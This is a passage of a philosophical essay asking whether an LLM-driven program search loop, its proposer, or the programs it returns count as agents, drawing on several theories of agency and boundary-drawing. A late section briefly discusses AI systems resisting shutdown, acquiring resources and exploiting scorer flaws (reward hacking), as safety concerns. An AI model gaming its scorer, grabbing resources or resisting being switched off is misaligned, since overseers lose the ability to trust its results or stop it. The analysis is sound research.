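The tests so far mainly examine how a system's behaviour relates to an outcome. The loop does well on several of them, although it consists only of a text generator, a measuring program and a comparison of numbers. Stricter accounts also require an agent to keep itself going, to plan, or to judge when to act. If these accounts are right, a search loop could be a powerful optimizer without the loop or its proposer being an agent.

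### A standard of one's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- *Individuality.* An agent marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because someone groups them, whereas a cell builds the membrane around itself.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* An agent changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in much the same way, but only the diver brought the fall about.
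- *Normativity.* An agent's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organization.

A person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but the movements don't count as agency because they aren't governed by any standard. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard, but the mother is the source of the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

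The loop meets only part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an individual, which is a network of processes in which each depends on another, enables another, and would run down if isolated. The proposer needs prompts, the prompts draw on the archive, the archive needs scores, and the scorer needs programs from the proposer. But the cycle doesn't maintain its parts, because the weights and the code stay on a disk whether or not anyone runs them.

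The definition also requires an agent's actions to help maintain the processes that constitute the agent. A high score does not help keep the loop running. If the user has set a target score, the run ends when the loop reaches it, and otherwise continues until the budget runs out.

The loop does better on asymmetry than the proposer because it determines what to test next. The proposer writes only when other code sends it a prompt, so it is more like the kitten.

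Normativity is the biggest obstacle. A user wrote the scorer, and Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat "optimization according to an externally fixed function" as a model of agency. Counting the scorer as part of the loop doesn't help because, they add, a subsystem that applies a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the system's state is an outside constraint. Swapping the scorer makes the two-edit loop return Bs instead of As, but leaves the loop no better or worse off. A frozen proposer has nothing at stake either, because its weights stay the same whether a draft is good or bad.

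These conditions don't exclude machines in principle. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents made of self-sustaining habits rather than living cells. A proposer that trains during the search is a little closer to this, since ways of writing that score well become more common and so are reinforced further.

A loop can fail this test and still be goal-directed. Babcock and McShea (2024) hold in *Agency as Internal Control* that goal-directedness arises from structures outside the thing being directed, and they distinguish it from self-directedness. On that view, the loop could be goal-directed because of its scorer without directing itself.

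### Planning and judgement

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) judges goal-directedness by a system's abilities rather than by self-maintenance. It separates the objectives a system was designed or selected to do well at from the goals the system itself has, and lists six traits that make a system goal-directed in its own right. A standard loop with a frozen proposer rates roughly as follows.

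| Trait | Loop | Proposer, within one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None | Some, since it can describe itself and its task |
| Planning: considers many possible sequences of actions | None across rounds | Some, if it reasons first |
| Consequentialism: chooses by the value of outcomes | Strong | Unclear |
| Scale: takes account of distant and long-term effects | Only those the scorer measures | Unclear |
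| Coherence: works as a unit towards one plan | One standard, but no plan | Fairly high |
| Flexibility: changes its plans with circumstances | Adapts to new test problems | Adapts to the prompt |

Ngo treats every trait as a matter of degree, so we can't use the list to give a flat "no". Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the traits, while a satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around congestion. The loop is closer to the navigator than to a person. It is very good at choosing by results but has almost no capacity to plan.

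Ngo also discusses a definition from Hubinger and colleagues, who call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A program search loop fits this definition almost exactly. Ngo objects that the definition doesn't distinguish planners, such as humans, from gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. The loop resembles gradient descent in that nothing in it accepts a poor program in round 50 because that program will be useful in round 80. FunSearch's archive does keep weaker programs, but only because a general rule preserves variety.

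It is less certain that the proposer is not an agent. Ngo thought language models might learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still acquire none of the six traits, because training has to select for the abilities that make up agency. Developers have since trained models to use tools and complete long tasks. AgenticEvolve's model studied wasted space in bins before submitting its first program, which is planning by any ordinary standard.

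*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines agency as requiring five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a weighing of what matters in the present situation. Under this definition, a system that entirely lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable. Ferreira accepts that feedback can steer behaviour towards a target, but argues that it doesn't explain which of several possible targets should matter now, or whether to act at all.

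The loop has a rough version of four elements. It receives scores, has a fixed objective, rejects invalid programs and builds on its results. But it doesn't weigh considerations against each other. It starts another round because it is programmed to, even if it found nothing in the last thousand. Most of AgenticEvolve's agents on the equation problems, by contrast, stopped long before their limit, which looks more like a judgement about whether to continue.

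Ferreira's own examples make this distinction hard to apply. Ferreira counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an autonomous agent, and it isn't obvious what such a program weighs that FunSearch doesn't. The five elements need only be present in part, so a generous reader could count the loop as an agent too.

### Selection and control

A system can do without foresight if its mistakes do no harm. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* makes this easier to see by dividing optimization into two types, selection and control.

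A *selection* process can try any option, evaluate it, and discard it. Trying one option doesn't affect how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A *control* process can follow only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, and each turn it makes changes which turns are possible next.

In an ordinary run, the loop is a clear case of selection. The two-edit loop discards three drafts in every round, and they have no further effect. Selection also makes optimization power easier to define for the loop than for a missile, because an observer can compare the loop's result with other programs the scorer has rated but has to imagine the routes the missile didn't take.

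Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a real game, in which it can't take back a move, by searching through imaginary moves before each real one. Demski considers such a program clearly agent-like, and thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before that point, perhaps around plants or guided missiles. A program search loop also searches, but it has no equivalent of the real game to control.

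There is some control inside the search as well. Each test uses up some of a limited supply of computing time, so a good search has to choose its next test carefully, especially when each test takes a lot of it. If even one test took more computing time than was available, the system would have to produce one answer without testing it, which is pure control. In a program search loop, the proposer would have to do most of the choosing, so a scorer that needs a lot of computing time gives builders a reason to use a proposer that plans.

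A search that runs its scorer on real hardware is still selection rather than control if a failed test leaves no damage behind. TTT-Discover had to run its graphics processor programs on a real one to score them, but a slow program only wasted a little time.

Suppose the two-edit loop's scorer prefers A, and testing a B permanently breaks the only test machine. The loop tests its four drafts in order and returns the best one it managed to test. If the first draft is a B, the loop never gets to test an A. If the first draft is an A, the loop returns an A whatever the later drafts are. It therefore returns an A 60% of the time, the same as with one draft. When testing a B did not break the machine, the other three drafts raised this figure to 97.4%.

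With milder damage, whether testing reduces harm depends on how often people will use the edit. Suppose testing a B does as much harm as using it once later. Four drafts contain 1.6 Bs on average. An untested draft has a 40% chance of being a B, compared with 2.6% for the tested winner, so testing reduces the total expected harm only if people will use the edit at least five times. Demski counts such problems as control because every trial has real consequences.

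Deployment also introduces control, because AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling function assigns real jobs to real machines and can't rerun a day that went badly. The function is a simple controller that does no searching of its own. The loop that found it is still a selection process, since engineers decided whether to use its result.

If a company let the loop deploy each new program automatically and scored it on live results, that separation would disappear, because every candidate would affect real jobs. Customers might also respond by submitting different jobs, so one program's effects would change the next one's score. The loop would then be doing control, with the same code and no more foresight than before.

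Demski doesn't offer the distinction between selection and control as a test of agency, and is unsure whether it separates two kinds of system. It may instead separate two ways of analysing a system. Calling the loop a selection process therefore doesn't prove that it isn't an agent, but it does explain how the loop can get good results without abilities that an agent would need in a world where mistakes can't be undone.

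### The comparison with natural selection

Natural selection is the best-known process that produces apparent design without a designer. According to Robert Wilson's review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), its main conclusion is that treating evolved organisms as if they were agents is often justified, but treating selection itself as one often goes too far and causes confusion. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha likewise holds that evolution has no goal, although the organisms it produces can behave in goal-directed ways.

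As with Dennett's appeal to good design, this supports treating a packing function as an agent, but not the loop that found it.

Even for organisms, Okasha adds a condition called *unity of purpose*: an organism's traits must have evolved because they serve one overall goal, its fitness. A parasite called the liver fluke can make an ant climb every evening up a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it. The ant's foraging serves its own fitness but its climbing serves the fluke's, so a biologist who treats the ant as a single agent will misunderstand it.

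Programs in an archive should usually meet this condition, because the scorer rates each program as a whole. But given the copying that Kwon and colleagues observed, a piece of code might spread without improving any score if it did little harm.

The loop itself is less unified, because when the scorer scores B higher than A, the proposer is still more likely to propose A, and the selection rule works against that tendency. But Wilson points out that people are often divided too and that unity comes in degrees, so a partly divided system could still be an agent.

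The analogy with evolution has limits, and two of them favour treating the loop as an agent. One is that the loop has a fixed, explicit scorer. Nature has no explicit standard of fitness, and an organism's fitness can change when the organisms around it change. Okasha finds no theoretical basis for the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness, whereas the best score in Sander's loop cannot fall.

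Okasha's most promising candidate for what genuinely goal-directed processes have in common is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Evolution has no such state. The loop has something like one in its scorer, although the scorer only rates programs after they are written and doesn't describe a good one beforehand.

The loop's variation is also informed, because the proposer works from the parent programs and often a description of the problem. Genetic mutations, by contrast, don't become more likely because they would be useful. Informed variation can also be narrower, as it was in Gurkan and colleagues' editing experiment.

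In both respects the loop is more like animal breeding. When a pigeon breeder selects birds with fuller tails, the process has a goal, but the goal is the breeder's. In program search, the person in the breeder's role writes the selection criterion in advance and takes no part in the selection itself. A defender of the "neither" view can therefore accept that an explicit goal guides the search and still deny that the goal belongs to the loop.

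*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how a slow outer process, such as death for animals or bankruptcy for firms, keeps a faster but fallible inner learner in check. People usually look for agents among the animals and the firms' managers, not in death or bankruptcy. By analogy, the scorer would be the outer check and the proposer would be the likelier agent, but a frozen proposer learns nothing lasting from the scorer.

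### Does it matter who chose the goal?

One reply is that a borrowed goal is still a goal if it organizes behaviour. An architect who designs a hospital for a client is pursuing the client's goal and is still an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) builds this idea into a looser notion called *functional agency*, which allows a system's goal to come from outside but requires the system to choose how to pursue it. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes.

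There is a good case that the loop meets the first and third conditions, but the second is less certain. An archive records each program's score, but any generalizing from those scores happens in the proposer. Miehling and colleagues rate language models low on this condition because they think the models know correlations rather than what an action would cause. The loop does at least run its programs and measure the effects. Miehling and colleagues also argue that a system can have abilities that its parts lack, and Ngo agrees that a group of specialists could be much more agentic than any member.

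Even for stricter theorists, where a goal came from can't be the only issue. Evolution gave animals hunger, and we still say a hungry animal is looking for food. Ferreira says that an agent can be autonomous even if its goals came from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that some norms, such as social ones, originate outside the individual, but they expect the individual to adopt them and to be affected by success or failure. An animal that ignores hunger dies, and an architect who ignores the client may lose the job, but the loop loses nothing by scoring zero.

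The disagreement is about whether an agent needs a stake in the outcome. Knowing whether the loop has a stake doesn't help predict which program it will return. Having a stake seems more relevant to whether anything can go well or badly for the loop.

Another objection is that strict conditions exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings that cannot act intentionally seem capable of genuine agency. A bacterium passes Barandiaran's test, but it has little of the planning or scale on Ngo's list. A firm might do well on Barandiaran's test, since its sales pay for the staff who make the sales and it can go bankrupt. But if its departments compete with one another, it could lack Ngo's coherence and Okasha's unity of purpose.

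Some biologists would accept that a bacterium is not an agent. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne) argues that current biology doesn't support the idea that all organisms have an agency that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Still, the strict accounts of agency disagree about familiar cases, so their shared doubts about the loop carry less weight than they first appear to. The reasons for those doubts also differ. Some accounts require planning and others require a stake in one's own survival, and a builder could add either to the loop without the other.

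### What a loop without an agent can do

If neither the loop nor its proposer is an agent, some worries become weaker. Ngo, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with a wide range of goals. But a system will take such steps for that reason only if it plans towards large-scale goals. An ordinary loop doesn't plan across rounds and gains nothing from running longer, so there is little reason to expect it to resist being switched off or to hold back a good program for later.

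The verdict does not limit what the loop can find. The scheduling function saves Google the same computing power whether or not an agent wrote it, and natural selection produced eyes and wings without planning them.

The loop can cause harm even if neither it nor the proposer is an agent. A flaw in the scorer and enough drafts were sufficient to produce the program that won the memory-saving search by dropping nothing, without any scheme behind it. If programs that took more than their share of memory scored higher, selection would keep them, and the loop would acquire resources even though nothing in it was seeking them. Restricting what a candidate program can access is therefore just as necessary when no agent is involved.

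Even if neither the loop nor the proposer is an agent, the program the loop returns could still be one. If a user asks for a program that trades shares or plays a strategy game, and planning ahead raises the score, the loop will tend to keep programs that plan. Evolution has no goals on Okasha's account, but it produced animals that have them. The user would have to test the returned program separately, whatever the verdict on the loop.

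## Does the answer depend on where the observer draws the boundary?

The proposer, the loop and the program the loop returns are different systems, so people who disagree about agency may be judging different things. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, so two careful observers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. They call a set of such choices a reference frame, or *frame* for short.

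### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, which they divide into four conditions. To check each condition, an observer first has to make a choice:

- *Boundary.* The observer has to decide what belongs to the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
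- *Source of action.* A wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its own fall, but a bird is the source of its wingbeats. In a causal model, the answer depends on which variables the observer includes.
- *Meaningful goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a rule for dismissing such goals.
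- *Meaningful adaptation.* A policy that gives a fixed response to each input changes its output when the input changes, but its rule stays the same. The observer has to decide which kind of change counts.

Abel and colleagues make a purely philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. Their conclusion covers every measurement of agency, but their supporting claims are weaker. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers in some cases. The two-edit loop is one of these cases, since under the causal test its coarse graph contains an agent and its detailed graph does not.

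Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but the need to make them doesn't imply that they are. A train passenger's speed also depends on the frame, because the passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. Physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has supplied such a rule for agency.

### Four boundaries around one loop

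An observer could draw the boundary of a program search loop in at least four places. In the table, the *searcher* is the proposer, the archive and the selection rule, and the *project* is the loop and the people who choose its scorer.

| System | Inputs | Actions | Goal it could have | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Prompts | Writing new programs | Doing what the prompt asks | Outside |
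| Searcher | Task description and scores | Submitting programs for scoring and returning one | A high score from an outside scorer | Outside |
| Loop | Task description and starting program | Returning a program | A high score by its own standard | Inside |
| Project | Evidence of how well programs work in practice | Using programs and rewriting scorers | Solving the practical problem | Inside |

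The scorer belongs to the environment in the first two rows and to the agent in the last two. Reinforcement learning researchers usually place the reward outside the agent, even when the agent's body computes it, because the agent can't change it at will. That convention favours drawing the boundary around the searcher and leaving the scorer outside.

The boundary also determines how an observer describes a scorer swap. If the searcher is the agent, its environment has changed and it has adapted. If the loop is the agent, the experimenter has replaced part of it. If the project is the agent, changing the scorer can be one of its actions, as it was when researchers corrected the scorer in the memory-saving search.

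The source of an action also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. The proposer writes only when other code prompts it, whereas the searcher produces its own prompts once a run is under way. But a person started the run, perhaps because an employer asked for it, so an observer has to decide how far back to trace the action.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to letting an outside agent draw the boundary. If an outside agent has to separate each system from its surroundings, then another agent has to separate that agent from its own surroundings, and so on without end. This regress would be a serious problem if drawing a boundary were what made something an agent, but it matters less if the observer is only choosing what to measure.

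An organism may determine its own boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines a system as autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that constitute it, and proposes testable claims about agency at stated scales. A program search loop regenerates neither its code nor its proposer's weights, so this approach gives an observer no natural place to draw the loop's boundary.

### What changes with the boundary

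Moving the boundary can change a calculated result even when the system stays the same. Jiang (2019) gives a simple example in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A learning program has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half. The program can't tell the two kinds of case apart, so it predicts 0.5 every time.

Suppose the program can't tell them apart because an earlier processing step removes the difference. If that step belongs to the environment, the program faces only one kind of case and its prediction is exactly right. If the step belongs to the program, there are two kinds of case and the prediction is off by 0.5 in each, an average squared error of 0.25. With plenty of data, a standard formula guarantees an average reward of at least

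$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{\text{average squared error}}.$$

The guarantee is 0.5 with the first boundary and −0.5 with the second, even though no reward is negative and the program earns 0.5 on average either way. Jiang solves this by restating the analysis in terms of quantities that don't depend on the boundary, which makes the guarantee 0.5 in both cases.

The same approach works for program search. The scorer swap changes the two-edit loop's output by the same amount whether the observer counts the scorer as part of the agent or the environment. Observers who disagree about the boundary can still agree on every program, every score and the effect of every intervention.

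Even the labels "agent" and "environment" are interchangeable under some formal definitions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that maps a history to an action, and an environment as a rule that maps a history to an observation. Swapping actions and observations therefore turns any agent into an environment, and vice versa. Under this definition, the scorer could be an agent whose observations are programs and whose actions are scores.

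Interventions still distinguish the searcher from the scorer, because replacing the scorer changes which edits the searcher returns, but replacing the searcher does not change the scorer.

### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the model an observer uses to describe it. One of their arguments generalizes the question of whether a mouse wants any cheese or one particular piece. If the statements $S = \{p_1, \ldots, p_n\}$ describe a system's goal, adding another statement, $p_{n+1}$, gives a narrower goal that may fit the same behaviour.

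Similarly, the goal of a loop that improves code could be described as "a high score" or "a fast, correct program". If the scorer gives high scores to fast, correct programs and to no others, both descriptions fit every run. A scorer that rewards slow programs would distinguish the two descriptions, because only the first predicts that the loop will start returning slow programs. A scorer that fails to check correctness would also distinguish them, as happened in Oved and colleagues' transaction-scheduling searches.

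The scorer swap therefore distinguishes between these two descriptions, but no set of experiments can do so for every pair. For example, "a high score" and "a high score until 2040" predict the same behaviour until 2040.

MEG can also help choose between broad and narrow goals. Suppose A edits in the two-edit loop come in a short and a long version, and the proposer writes each with probability 0.3. The scorer gives both versions 1 and B edits 0. When drafts tie for the highest score, the loop returns either the one it wrote first or the shortest.

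| Goal attributed (scores in nats, maximum 1.10) | Ties go to the first draft | Ties go to the shortest draft |
|---|---|---|
| Any A edit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A short A edit | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Preferably a short A, otherwise a long A | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The broad goal predicts best if the loop ignores length. If the loop favours short edits, the best predictor of the three is the goal that accepts any A edit but prefers a short one. Observers who disagree about whether FunSearch's tendency towards shorter programs is noise could compare their descriptions this way.

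However, the scores depend on how the observer describes the options. With only two types of edit, A and B, the loop scored 0.57 for returning an A. Splitting A into two types lowers the score to 0.30, because a random choice among the three types is an A two-thirds of the time instead of half.

A more extreme description reverses the ranking of the loop and its proposer. If the observer distinguished 99 types of A edit, the loop would score 0.01 and the proposer 1.18. The proposer would score higher because it writes A edits far less often than random choice would, and MEG counts avoiding a goal as much as pursuing it.

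Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a score means little without the description used to calculate it. But two observers who use the same description will calculate the same score, and the swap has the same effect on the share of A edits however many types of A an observer distinguishes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what "objective" means.

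### A whole whose parts have other aims

An observer who draws a wider boundary can find an aim that none of the parts has. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* discusses this possibility for firms, courts and states. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit had earlier shown that a group can hold a view that no member shares.

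For example, suppose a committee of three engineers holds separate votes on whether a program is fast, correct and safe, and deploys it only if all three votes pass. One engineer doubts only its speed, another only its correctness, and the third only its safety. Each vote passes two to one, so the committee deploys a program that every engineer would have rejected.

Something similar happens in the two-edit loop when the scorer rates B higher. The proposer writes more As than Bs and the selection rule favours neither type, yet the loop returns B in 87% of rounds. A loop with an archive also has rough equivalents of List's three conditions. Its stored scores represent how earlier programs performed, its scorer and selection rule determine which results are better, and it acts by testing and returning programs.

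This argument does not require the parts to be agents themselves. List holds that biological, electronic and social systems can all be agents, and suggests that group agents are AI systems with social hardware.

List's case for treating group agents as real also depends on explanation. If social scientists can't explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to believe it is one. The people who happen to be walking down a street don't qualify as a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. List regards successful interpretation as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett regards it as what agency consists in.

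This argument is weaker for a program search loop than for a firm, because a short summary of the loop's design can explain its results without mentioning a goal.

Critics of group agency object that members can vote strategically. The engineer who doubts the program's safety could also vote against its speed, and the committee would then reject the program. Someone who looked only at the committee would not see why it did so.

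A proposer with its own goal could influence a loop in the same way, by writing only A edits regardless of which edits the scorer rates higher.

### Comparing frames

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, although they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. The frame that predicts best can depend on the period observed. Suppose a team wants A edits, but its scorer mistakenly gives B edits higher scores. The team notices after ten rounds, corrects the scorer and runs another 990.

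| Prediction made before the first round | Correct in the first ten rounds | Correct in all 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| B, because the loop's scorer prefers B | 87.0% | 3.4% |
| A, because the project's people want A | 13.0% | 96.6% |

An observer who heard about the correction when it happened and switched from B to A would be right 97.3% of the time. But the observer could not have predicted the correction from anything in the loop.

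A good frame should also remain accurate when someone changes part of the system. For example, "it returns what the current scorer rates highly" is still true after the scorer is replaced.

Leaving out a variable can produce a less stable description. Kenton and colleagues note that if a causal graph omits a system's real utility, their method may label one of the utility's causes as the utility. In a bin-packing search, a graph that includes the number of bins but not the score would make using fewer bins look like the goal. That description would fail if someone introduced a scorer that ignored the number of bins.

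Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that an experimenter knows how to measure and change. A scorer easily meets this standard, but "what the team really wants" doesn't until someone explains how to measure it.

The best boundary also depends on what someone wants to change. Someone who wants fewer edits to off-limits code, such as the edit in the memory-saving search, should study the proposer and its prompts. Stopping the loop from keeping such edits means fixing the scorer. If the same mistake appears in one search after another, the people who write and check the scorers need to change how they work.

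Questions of responsibility usually require the widest boundary. List argues that people can be responsible for what an AI system does by operating, authorizing or designing it. In program search, those people could include the engineer who starts the run, the manager who approves the result and whoever wrote the scorer.

List warns that the combined responsibility of the individuals involved may still seem too small for the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. One remedy is to hold the company itself responsible, as well as any individuals.

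List tentatively extends this idea to AI systems, but only to those that can function as moral agents. For other autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, List recommends arranging in advance for someone else to take on the liability. A loop that only compares scores can't weigh moral reasons, so a company that uses one would need such an arrangement. The company might be right that no employee chose the harmful program the loop picked, but its employees would still have written the scorer and put the program to use.
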